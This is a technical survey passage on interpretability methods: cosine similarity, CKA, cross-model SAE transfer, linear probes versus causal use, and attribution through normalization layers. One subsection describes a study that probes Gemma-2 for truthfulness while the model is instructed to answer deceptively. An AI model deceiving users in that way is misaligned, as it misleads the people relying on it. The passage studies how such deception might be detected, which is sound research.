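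An invariant score can still be uninformative. Researchers found that the activations of any two tokens in the later layers of language models tend to have a high cosine, and concluded that activations lie in a narrow cone. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the high cosines to a few coordinates. A cosine is a sum over coordinates, with coordinate i contributing xᵢyᵢ/(‖x‖‖y‖). They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They also removed the largest contributor and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining coordinates explained.

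| Model | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Variation explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% |
| Word2Vec (one fixed vector per word) | 0.13 | 3% | 99.8% |

In GPT-2, the figure in the last column falls to 23% when three coordinates are removed. The token pairs that look similar in the full space are therefore mostly different from those that look similar without those three.

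Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity also dominate the model's computation, which would justify their influence on the score. They set individual coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measured the change in the models' predictions. The coordinates that most affected cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions, though the mismatch was weaker in BERT's final layer. A coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity depends on its size, but its effect on the model also depends on the weights that multiply it.

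To correct this, they standardized each coordinate by subtracting its mean over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. The cosines then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, and an apparent decline in the quality of later layers disappeared. But standardization works only if the large shared component lies along an axis. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, which comes entirely from the first coordinate. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (7.8, −6.4) and (6.4, −7.8). The cosine is still 0.98, but each coordinate now contributes half of it, so rescaling the coordinates separately cannot isolate the shared component.

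Whitening does not depend on the axes, because it multiplies the centred activations by the inverse square root of their whole covariance matrix. Its drawback is that it inflates the directions with the least variance. When Sweeney used whitening to transfer an SAE from one model to another, the reconstruction error was nearly five times as large as with a plain rotation.

### Embeddings whose scale is arbitrary

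Cosines are even less trustworthy when a model's output depends only on inner products between two sets of vectors. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies recommender systems that learn a vector for every user and every item and predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of their vectors. Multiplying one coordinate by 10 in every item vector and dividing it by 10 in every user vector leaves all the predictions unchanged. But it moves items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (10, 1) and (10, −1), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.98.

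The training objective determines whether the scale is fixed. Steck and colleagues analysed a common objective that penalizes only the product of the two learned matrices, so every rescaling is an equally good solution. In the full-rank case, one of these solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero. A second objective penalizes each matrix separately, much as weight decay does, and has a unique solution apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether that solution gives the best measure of similarity in meaning. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) attributes the problem to the training objective, and proves that constraining every vector to length 1 during training removes the freedom to rescale.

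The residual stream of a transformer cannot be rescaled in this way, but a head's queries and keys can, at least without rotary embeddings, so the cosine between two keys is as arbitrary as the cosine between two items. The final normalization layer allows the same rescaling for the unembedding matrix U. If the model does not also use U as its embedding, multiplying one of the layer's gains by 10 and dividing the matching column of U by 10 leaves every logit unchanged but changes the cosines between tokens' unembedding vectors.

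If we consider only the last step of the model, even more changes are possible. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the probability of token y after text x as proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final normalized activation and γ(y) is the token's unembedding vector. For any invertible matrix A and fixed vector γ₀, the replacements

γ → A(γ − γ₀),  λ → (A⁻¹)ᵀλ

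preserve every probability, because the matrices cancel in the inner product and γ₀ only shifts all the logits equally.

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed the causal inner product to remove this ambiguity. Their aim was to make concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, correspond to perpendicular directions. The formula is

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀΣ⁻¹γ′

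where Σ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary and γ and γ′ are differences between tokens' vectors, so that γ₀ cancels. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains, this equals the ordinary inner product after whitening. When A multiplies the vectors, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and A cancels. In the item example, stretching the first coordinate tenfold also multiplies its variance by 100, so the inner product of (10, 1) and (10, −1) is 100/100 − 1 = 0, as it was before the stretch.

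A change δ in the final activation has a matching length, √(δᵀΣδ). The algebra in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) shows that this is the root-mean-square change in the logits after subtracting their average change. Changes along directions the unembedding ignores therefore have almost no length. Because λ comes after the final normalization, this length does not include the effect entropy neurons have through the normalization's divisor.

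The evidence that this geometry is useful is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a dictionary trained on whitened unembedding vectors found meaningful features, but one trained on the original vectors did not. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested whether whitening with Σ helps align a model's representations of two languages. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the directions from Σ gave no measurable improvement over random directions with the same spectrum. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the causal inner product is defined for the fixed unembedding vectors and not for input-dependent activations. In the middle of the network, later sublayers also read the stream, and Σ contains no information about their weights.

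This inner product is not the only invariant measure of similarity either. One could, for example, call two tokens similar if their logits rise and fall together across many texts. That measure uses only the model's outputs, so A does not affect it, but it may rank pairs of tokens differently.

### What CKA ignores

Cosines compare vectors within one space. To compare two layers or two models, whose activations may have different numbers of coordinates, researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA). It starts from two matrices X and Y that hold the activations for the same n inputs, with the mean of each column subtracted. The n × n matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ contain the inner products between inputs, and

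CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is √⟨K, K⟩. The score is 1 if the two matrices are proportional. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) added the centring step because, without it, alignment did not correlate well with performance. The division, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains, makes the score invariant to overall scale.

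Linear CKA is therefore invariant to rotation, uniform rescaling and adding the same vector to every activation. These invariances only partly match those of a transformer.

| Change | Can the model's function stay the same? | Does CKA stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate an RMSNorm model's residual stream | Yes, with rewritten weights | Yes |
| Rescale each token's final activation by its own factor | Yes, with the same weights | No |
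| Apply an invertible matrix to a head's keys | Yes, with rewritten weights | No |
| Rotate an MLP's neurons | Generally not | Yes |
| Add one vector to every residual activation of an RMSNorm model | Generally not | Yes |

CKA has too little invariance for the second and third rows and too much for the last two. For instance, a high score between two MLP layers does not show that their individual neurons do similar things.

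High-variance directions can also dominate CKA. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) derives a condition under which the largest eigenvalue controls the score in image generators. The same can happen in any network. Suppose two models share one direction with variance 100, and each also has 99 directions with variance 1 that are unrelated to the other model's. The shared direction contributes 10,000 to ⟨K, L⟩ and the rest contribute nothing, so CKA is 10,000/10,099, or 0.99, even though 99 of the 100 directions don't match. Karasan also cites a finding by Hayne and colleagues that common similarity measures can track what a linear probe could extract more closely than what the network uses.

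### Models from separate training runs

Two models trained from different random weights might be close to reparameterizations of each other, though not exact ones. McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that such models compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a random rotation. The main evidence comes from nine Pythia-70m models trained with different random seeds. An SAE trained on one model and applied to another reconstructed most internal layers worse than a constant prediction would. When McCann first applied a rotation fitted between the two models' activations, the SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

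The fitted rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, compared with about 32 for random rotations in 512 dimensions. Relabelling the coordinates would hardly have reduced this distance, because the rotations were almost as far from the nearest permutation.

One of McCann's results fits poorly with this account. SAEs trained separately on different seeds had closely matching decoder directions, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. McCann explains this by saying that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But an SAE's encoder and decoder work in the same space, so a rotation should turn both. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match for a direction among 4,096 others would typically have a cosine below 0.2. The decoders may match because the SAEs started from the same random weights and many decoder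 directions moved little during training, but McCann does not report how the SAEs were initialized. The match is therefore poor evidence of shared features, and it doesn't support the rotation account either.

The recovered reconstruction is also weaker evidence than it appears. In a small model trained on bracket sequences, McCann's SAEs explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A rotation that only lines up the main directions of variance could therefore produce a good score. A stricter check is whether each latent fires on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44 after the rotation, which suggests that the models share some structure but are far from rotated copies of each other.

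In the small model, McCann also tried to rewrite one seed's weights to reproduce another's, and found no rewriting that came close. The effects of removing individual components in one seed correlated with those in another at only 0.52 to 0.69. McCann fitted a separate rotation at each point in the network, whereas a true reparameterization uses the same rotation throughout.

Sweeney ran a more direct test on Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, two generations that were pretrained separately, and measured how well one model's activation for a token predicts the other's for the same token. Sweeney fitted each kind of map on 70,656 tokens, pooled over three layers, and tested it on the same number of new tokens. In the table, 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than predicting the average.

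| Map from one model to the other | R² on new text |
|---|---|
| Same coordinates | −0.97 |
| Best permutation | −0.74 |
| Best signed permutation | −0.72 |
| Best rotation | 0.15 |
| Regularized linear regression | 0.47 |

Sweeney's rotation explains only 15% of the variance, but this does not directly contradict McCann's 85% to 99%. McCann's figure measures how well an SAE reconstructs the rotated activations, not how closely they match the other model's activations token by token. Sweeney's models also differ more than McCann's Pythia seeds, which share an architecture and training data. Sweeney standardized the activations first, which can make a rotation fit worse. But even the regression, which could mix and stretch the coordinates freely, left more than half of the variance unexplained.

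A small part of the coordinate system carried over between the models. Fifteen of the 1,536 coordinates kept the same partner and sign across four sets of text. For the six with opposite signs, Sweeney perturbed the matched coordinates in both models and compared the changes in the logits. The changes had a correlation of 0.19 with the sign flipped and about −0.02 without it flipped.

Fine-tuned versions of the same base model are much easier to match. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, 96% of the coordinates kept their index, and in several other families all of them did. When the coordinates already match, fitting a new map can increase the error. An SAE moved from the base model to the mathematics version had a normalized error of 0.67 in the original coordinates and 1.12 after a fitted rotation.

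In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare models with no common ancestor, without looking for a fixed correspondence between them. They create variants of each model by altering components that a given task doesn't use. They then test whether a similarity score, based on how well a linear map converts one model's activations into another's, distinguishes a model's own variants from the other model. If it doesn't, the pair scores close to 1. The variants show how much activations can differ when the mechanism is the same, a baseline that a single CKA value lacks.

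When GPT-2 and Pythia models had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, the average similarity score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found that the two families solve the task differently. The two smallest Pythia models still resembled some GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

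## Probes that read what the model does not use

A linear probe computes a score w·h + b from an activation h and predicts a label from the sign of the score. The score depends on the length of h, but the next sublayer receives a normalized copy of h that does not preserve its length. A probe can therefore separate two classes of activations that are indistinguishable after normalization.

### A probe that reads only length

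Suppose that a probe has to distinguish questions from statements, and that its weights are (1, 1) with b = −10.

| Label | Activation | Length | Probe score | Activation divided by its length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | (3, 4) | 5 | −3 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Statement | (4, 3) | 5 | −3 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Question | (6, 8) | 10 | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Question | (8, 6) | 10 | 4 | (0.8, 0.6) |

The probe classifies all four activations correctly. After normalization the two classes are identical, so no probe can do better than chance.

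This works because the four activations point in roughly the same direction, so their component along that direction grows with their length. If each class also contained the negatives of its activations, the best linear probe would get only 75% right. Real activations often share a large component, as the high cosines in the previous section showed.

Many researchers standardize activations before fitting a probe, but this does not remove the problem. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that most earlier work used raw activations, and it standardizes them using training-set statistics. This applies the same shift and rescaling to every activation, so classes that a linear probe could separate before remain separable. In the example, a probe on standardized activations still makes no errors.

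Standardization does help with a different problem. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) warns that without it, large norms dominate the steps of the fitting algorithm, so a probe's accuracy reflects the scale of the activations more than the information in them. This fitting problem can occur even if every activation has the same length.

### Controls for length

The simplest control is to train three probes on the same examples, one on the raw activation h, one on the normalized activation h/‖h‖, and one on the length ‖h‖ alone. If accuracy drops sharply after normalization, the raw probe depended on length. If accuracy stays the same, direction alone is enough to predict the label, but the raw probe may still use length if length also predicts the label, which the length-only probe tests.

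A stricter control trains the probe on exactly what the next sublayer receives, including the effect of the gain. For a LayerNorm with gain g and bias b, and ignoring ε, a probe with weights w computes

w · LayerNorm(x) = (v · x)/σ(x) + w · b,  where v = P(g ⊙ w)

Here σ(x) is the standard deviation of the entries of x, and P subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry. For example, multiplying weights of (1, 1, 0) by a gain of (2, 1, 1) entry by entry gives (2, 1, 0), and subtracting the mean gives v = (1, 0, −1). The activation (1, 2, 6) has v · x = −5. Adding 10 to every entry gives (11, 12, 16), which also has v · x = −5. With RMSNorm, P is omitted and ‖x‖/√d replaces σ(x).

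The fixed vector v accounts for both the centring and the gain. A raw probe fitted without a penalty on its weights can learn the effect of the gain, but it can also read the mean that LayerNorm discards. Requiring the entries of v to sum to zero prevents this. The division by σ(x) cannot be included in v because σ(x) differs from token to token.

### Length is often a small confound

Aparin and Gaintseva trained the three kinds of probe on seven models and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. The raw and normalized probes differed by at most 0.9 percentage points in all 28 combinations. The table shows four combinations, including the one with the highest length-only accuracy.

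| Model and concept | Raw | Normalized | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, truthfulness | 86.0% | 85.5% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sentiment | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 70.1% | 70.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, toxicity | 65.9% | 65.0% | 46.6% |

Gemma-2 is the hardest test because its norms vary the most. At the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the model, their standard deviation is 53% of their mean, compared with 6% to 9% in the other six models. Even so, the norm carries almost no information about these concepts.

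Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, reached a similar result for grammar. They used structural probes, which learn a matrix B such that ‖B(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² approximates the number of steps between words i and j in the sentence's grammatical tree. The score is the share of the tree's links that the probe recovers. B can absorb LayerNorm's centring and gain, and the bias cancels when one word's activation is subtracted from the other's. Comparing raw with layer-normalized activations therefore isolates the rescaling of each token.

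In GPT-2, the best probe scored 0.7755 on raw activations and 0.7741 on layer-normalized ones. This gap is too small to interpret, because Vigneaux and colleagues trained one probe at each depth and did not measure how much scores vary between training runs. Normalization lowered the score by an average of 0.005 over all depths, and the difference exceeded 0.015 only at the deepest points, where norms grow sharply.

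For probes like these, activation norm is usually a small confound. The risk is greater when a probe pools tokens from many positions. When Aparin and Gaintseva pooled all prompt tokens, the standard deviation of the norms rose to between 100% and 479% of the mean, partly because the first token often has an exceptionally large norm. If a label is more common at some positions than at others, a probe could predict the label from the norm. This can be checked every time, because training two extra probes takes little compute.

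### When the model does not use a decodable variable

A probe that ignores an activation's length can still read information from its direction that the model never uses, which is a larger problem than length. This happens partly because the skip path carries information forward whether or not a later sublayer uses it. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe distinguished two kinds of task with 1.000 accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B. The paper attributes this to differences in the tasks' vocabulary. Interventions had an effect only in a limited part of the network, and the probe did not help locate that part.

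In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied a task whose relevant variables are known exactly. They trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the most recent one still open. Probes partly recovered nesting depth (a correlation of 0.67 with the true value) and the distance between brackets in the nesting tree (0.35).

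Removing the depth direction from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Removing a two-dimensional subspace for distance had no measurable effect either, though removing a random two-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy by 0.197. But blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random attention link.

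This is good evidence that the model depends on the attention link, but weaker evidence that it ignores depth and distance. The probes read the stream after the final layer, and the ablation appears to act at the same point, when attention has already found the opener. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues removed the matching directions from the queries and keys instead, and attention to the right bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They conclude that attention probably does use this geometry. But they give no figure for random directions in this second test, and removing up to 32 dimensions of queries and keys in such a small model might disrupt attention whatever the directions represent.

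### Which parts of a probe direction matter

A probe direction may combine components that affect the output with others that do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated them with an SAE. They used a published truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instructions to answer factual questions deceptively. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. If the SAE writes the activation as a sum of latents with scores fᵢ and directions dᵢ, the probe's score is approximately

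w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

They ranked the latents by the size of w · dᵢ, and separately by how strongly the difference between the "True" and "False" logits responded to a small change in fᵢ. Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though this is more than the 0.6 expected by chance. They then removed sets of 16 latents and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Latents removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe score |
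|---|---|---|
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest effect on the logits per unit of change | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Largest contribution to the probe score, including fᵢ | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model does use what the probe reads in this case. Selecting the important latents by the probe's weights alone failed, since this ignores how active each latent is. When the selection included activity, 16 latents had nearly the same effect as the whole direction. The product fᵢ(w · dᵢ) is also more meaningful than w · dᵢ because it is invariant to rescaling. Doubling a latent's score fᵢ and halving its direction dᵢ leaves the SAE's reconstruction and the product unchanged, but halves w · dᵢ.

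Most of the changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33% in the test that measured it. The latents therefore influence the answer, but removing them does not make the model honest.

Similarly accurate probes can read quite different parts of an activation. Tiwari and colleagues also tried a logistic regression probe, and its training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 however strongly they penalized its weights. But the latents it weighted most changed with the penalty. About 23 of its top 30 were also in the unpenalized probe's top 30 when the penalty was weak, and only about 4 when it was strong.

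### When steering has no effect

Steering along a probe's direction can also test whether the model uses what the probe reads. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tried this on six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from step 1,000 onwards. Xun added a vector of length 1 along the probe direction and compared the change in the answer's logit margin with the changes from random vectors of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random ones. Four of the other five effects were harmful.

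Xun also divides the effect of the added vector by the typical size of the activation's component along the probe direction. This ratio never exceeded 0.11%, which Xun interprets as the model using the variable less and less while representing it more and more strongly. But the ratio depends on how the model is parameterized. Rewriting the weights to double the whole residual stream leaves the model's function unchanged, but it doubles the component and roughly halves the effect of a vector of length 1, so the ratio falls to about a quarter. Growth of the residual stream during training could lower the ratio in the same way. The comparison with random vectors avoids this problem because the rescaling shrinks both effects equally.

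Even a reliable null result does not show that the model ignores the feature. Suppose an activation is (s + n, n), where s is 1 or −1 depending on the feature and n is unrelated variation. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers s perfectly. If the network's output is the sum of the two coordinates, changing s from −1 to 1 raises the output by 2. But adding any multiple of (1, −1) to the activation leaves the output unchanged, because it raises one coordinate by as much as it lowers the other. The best probe's weights can point in a different direction from the one in which the feature moves the activation, which here is (1, 0).

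Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested both kinds of direction in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, using 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German. The sentences resemble "John told Mary to leave", where Mary leaves, and "John promised Mary to leave", where John does. Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered only 25% of questions about the "promised" type correctly, but a probe on its activations reached 90% accuracy. Steering along the probe's weights or along the difference between class averages corrected none of the wrong answers. Patching in activations from another sentence helped, most of all at layer 26, ten layers after the layer where the probe worked best.

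Lu and colleagues' own checks weaken the claim that the model encodes who leaves but does not use this in its answers. They retrained the probes without sentences containing a given main verb, then tested them on that verb. In the six smaller models, accuracy on the "promised" type fell by at least 30 points, which suggests that these probes had mostly learned to recognize verbs. In Qwen3-14B Instruct, it fell only from 0.958 to 0.944, but the size of the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's depends heavily on how the model is tested. The model scored 0.583 when choosing between two paraphrases of such sentences, which on its own would suggest unused knowledge. It scored 0.938 when the results were averaged over both orders of the answer options, and 0.500 under a third scoring method.

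### Information the architecture cannot read

A null result can mean that the architecture discards the property, as LayerNorm discards the mean, or only that the trained weights happen not to use it.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) illustrates both cases with an image model that counts objects. The model has one token for each patch of the image and an extra token, called CLS, from which such models normally take their answer. In the final layers, probes on object tokens recovered the count with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens did not change the answer. After the last attention sublayer in the standard design, patching them cannot change the answer, because nothing can move information from the object tokens to CLS. One or two layers earlier, attention could still have moved the count to CLS, but in the trained model it evidently did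 not.

Huang and Chang found the reverse in the middle layers, where probes recovered the count poorly from object tokens but patching a single token could change the model's answer from 1 to 2. Poor probe performance therefore doesn't show that an activation is unimportant.

| | The architecture cannot read it | The trained weights do not read it |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Mean of the stream before LayerNorm | Direction in the null space of a weight matrix |
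| Evidence | Algebra | Analysis of the weights, or interventions |
| Applies to | Every input | Every input if the weights prove it, otherwise the inputs tested |
| After fine-tuning | Still unreadable | May come into use |

Many directions fall between fully used and fully ignored. *HARP* (2025) detects hallucinations from a subspace with about 5% of the activation's dimensions, chosen because it has little influence on the next token. This weak influence comes from the trained weights, and it matters less to someone who only wants a warning signal.

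A model may also use a direction for something other than what the probe's label suggests. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a 160-million-parameter model at a stage of training when it picked the correct name less often than chance. A direction in its activations showed whether a name had appeared before, so it was a plausible cause of the errors. But removing more of this direction made the model's choices steadily worse, while removing control directions did not.

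### A procedure for testing a probe

These results suggest the following procedure for someone who wants to claim that a model uses what a probe reads.

1. Choose the sublayer that supposedly uses the information, and train the probe on its normalized input. If the fit needs a penalty, penalize the squared length of the weights, which a rotation preserves. A penalty on their absolute values makes the result depend on the axes.
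2. Train matching probes on raw activations and on length alone. Test all of them on groups of inputs absent from training, such as sentences with new verbs.
3. Fold the centring and gain into the probe's weights to obtain v, and compute the difference between the class averages as a second direction. Intervene along both before the chosen sublayer runs.
4. When removing a direction, restore the activation's original length. Removing the second coordinate of (3, 4) leaves (3, 0), and the shorter stream would give every later update more weight. Rescaling to (5, 0) avoids this.
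5. Compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. Removing a random direction from an activation with 4,096 entries removes on average only 1/4,096 of its squared length, so matching the number of directions is not enough.
6. Patch the whole activation from another input as well. If this changes the output but neither direction does, the model may still use the feature in a form that the probe missed.

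## Attribution through normalization layers

Attribution methods use the computation that follows an activation, so they can respect a network's invariances without special care. Gradients, for example, respect scale invariance, but this makes them a poor way to divide an output among a vector's coordinates. If the output doesn't depend on the vector's length, the coordinates' gradient-times-input attributions sum to zero, however large the output is.

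### Why the attributions sum to zero

Gradient-times-input attribution gives coordinate xᵢ the score xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ, where f is the output of interest, such as a logit. Researchers usually want the scores to add up to f, a property called completeness or conservation. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions determines whether they do. A function is homogeneous of degree k if f(cx) = cᵏf(x) for every positive number c. Differentiating both sides with respect to c and then setting c to 1 gives

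Σ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ = k f(x)

If a function is homogeneous of degree 1, its input-times-gradient scores add up to the output. ReLU networks without biases have this property, and Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth proved in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) that a single forward and backward pass through such a network is enough to compute an attribution that satisfies the standard axioms. If rescaling the input doesn't change the output, then f(cx) = f(x), so the degree is 0 and the scores add up to zero.

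At (3, 4), the function f = x₁/‖x‖ equals 0.6. Its derivatives are x₂²/‖x‖³ = 0.128 with respect to x₁ and −x₁x₂/‖x‖³ = −0.096 with respect to x₂. The table compares the resulting scores with two alternatives.

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, divisor held at 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fall in f after setting the coordinate to zero | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

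The score of −0.384 correctly reflects that the second coordinate lowers f by lengthening the vector. Removing that coordinate raises f from 0.6 to 1. But the scores don't divide the 0.6 between the coordinates.

In a transformer, a researcher can score the embedding and each sublayer's output by its inner product with the gradient of a logit with respect to the final residual stream. These scores add up to zero (ignoring ε), whether the logit is 2 or 20. Similarly, at every earlier sublayer, the output may have a large score, but the scores that reach the input through the normalization layer add up to zero, so only the skip path carries a nonzero total backwards.

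Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the exact loss when ε is positive. If R(x) and R(y) are the total scores before and after LayerNorm's centring and division, then

R(x) = R(y) · ε / (Var[x] + ε)

RMSNorm uses the average squared entry in place of the variance. At layer 9 of Qwen3-8B, an ε of 10⁻⁶ would leave about a millionth of the total. Ali and colleagues also compared the sum of the scores with the network's output on real inputs, and the two were almost anticorrelated for a transformer that classifies handwritten digits.

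### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed alongside their axioms, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the method satisfies completeness even for a scale-invariant function, but the individual scores are a problem. For text models, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of zero embedding vectors, and a path from zero to x changes only the scale of the input, which normalization removes. At αx, the gradient of a scale-invariant function is 1/α times the gradient at x, and the integral of 1/α from zero is infinite.

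A positive ε makes the integral finite, but the scores then depend on ε. With f = x₁/√(‖x‖² + ε) at (3, 4), the second coordinate's score is approximately

−0.384 (½ ln(100/ε) − 1)

and the first coordinate's score is whatever brings the sum to 0.6.

| ε | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.98 | −1.38 | 0.60 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.75 | −3.15 | 0.60 |
| 10⁻¹² | 6.41 | −5.81 | 0.60 |

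Each score grows in proportion to log(1/ε), although changing ε from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² barely changes f at the input. Nearly all the growth comes from points very close to zero, where no real activation lies.

Computers approximate the integral by a sum, usually over 20 to 300 steps according to Sundararajan and colleagues. With 300 equal steps and an ε of 10⁻⁶, the scores in this example are about 2.41 and −2.41. They add up to 0.003 instead of 0.6 because the steps miss the tiny region where f rises from zero. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check the sum, which would reveal the problem.

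"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" justifies the zero baseline by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero vector represents a completely unimportant word. The argument is weaker for a transformer with pre-normalization. Shortening an embedding makes it easier for later updates to outweigh it, but the first sublayer still receives almost the same input because the embedding is normalized first.

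A baseline taken from another input avoids the path through zero, but its length still affects the scores. Moving from (4, 3) to (3, 4) lowers f from 0.8 to 0.6, and integrated gradients gives each coordinate about −0.10. Starting from (8, 6), where f is also 0.8, gives −0.34 and 0.14. The total is again −0.2, but the second coordinate's score changes sign. Rescaling the baseline to the input's length removes this effect.

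### Holding the divisor constant

Ali and colleagues' remedy is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass an output's score backwards through the network and try to preserve the total at each layer. Their version treats the normalization divisor as a constant equal to its value on the current input. This makes the layer linear, so gradient times input preserves the total apart from biases. In code, this only requires blocking gradients through the divisor. Their version also treats attention weights as constants, for similar reasons.

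The attribution scores were tested by replacing every word of a text with an "unknown" token, restoring the words from the highest score to the lowest, and averaging the probability of the correct class along the way. A higher average means that the method ranked the useful words first.

| Dataset | Random order | Plain gradient times input | Attention weights constant | Divisor constant | Both constant |
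|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.664 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.673 | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| Emotions in tweets | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Hate in tweets | 0.640 | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |

Most of the improvement comes from the divisor. A text full of unknown tokens is an unnatural input, and Sundararajan and colleagues had warned that tests using such inputs cannot distinguish a poor attribution from an odd reaction by the model. Still, the consistent gain from one small change is good evidence that the plain gradient ranked words badly.

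Later LRP methods kept the rule. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that a similar rule works for RMSNorm. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) passes each coordinate's score through the normalization layer unchanged. For RMSNorm this is the same rule, because with a constant divisor each output coordinate is a fixed multiple of one input coordinate. For LayerNorm it is only an approximation, because subtracting the mean mixes the coordinates. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for image models, stops with an error if any normalization layer that computes its statistics from the input still has its ordinary gradient. This check is sensible because missing a single layer can lose almost all of the total score.

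Research on the internal components of language models uses the same device. Direct logit attribution divides the final stream into the contributions of the embedding and the sublayers, and scores each contribution c as U(g ⊙ c)/σ, where σ is the final divisor on the current input. (With LayerNorm, it subtracts the mean from c first.)

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, builds attribution graphs by first replacing the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network similar to an SAE that predicts MLP outputs from sparsely active features. For a given prompt, it then holds every attention weight and normalization divisor at its original value and adds correction terms for the transcoder's errors. The only remaining nonlinear steps are the features' activation functions, so each feature's input is an exact sum of contributions from earlier features,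 token embeddings and correction terms. These contributions are the edges of the graph.

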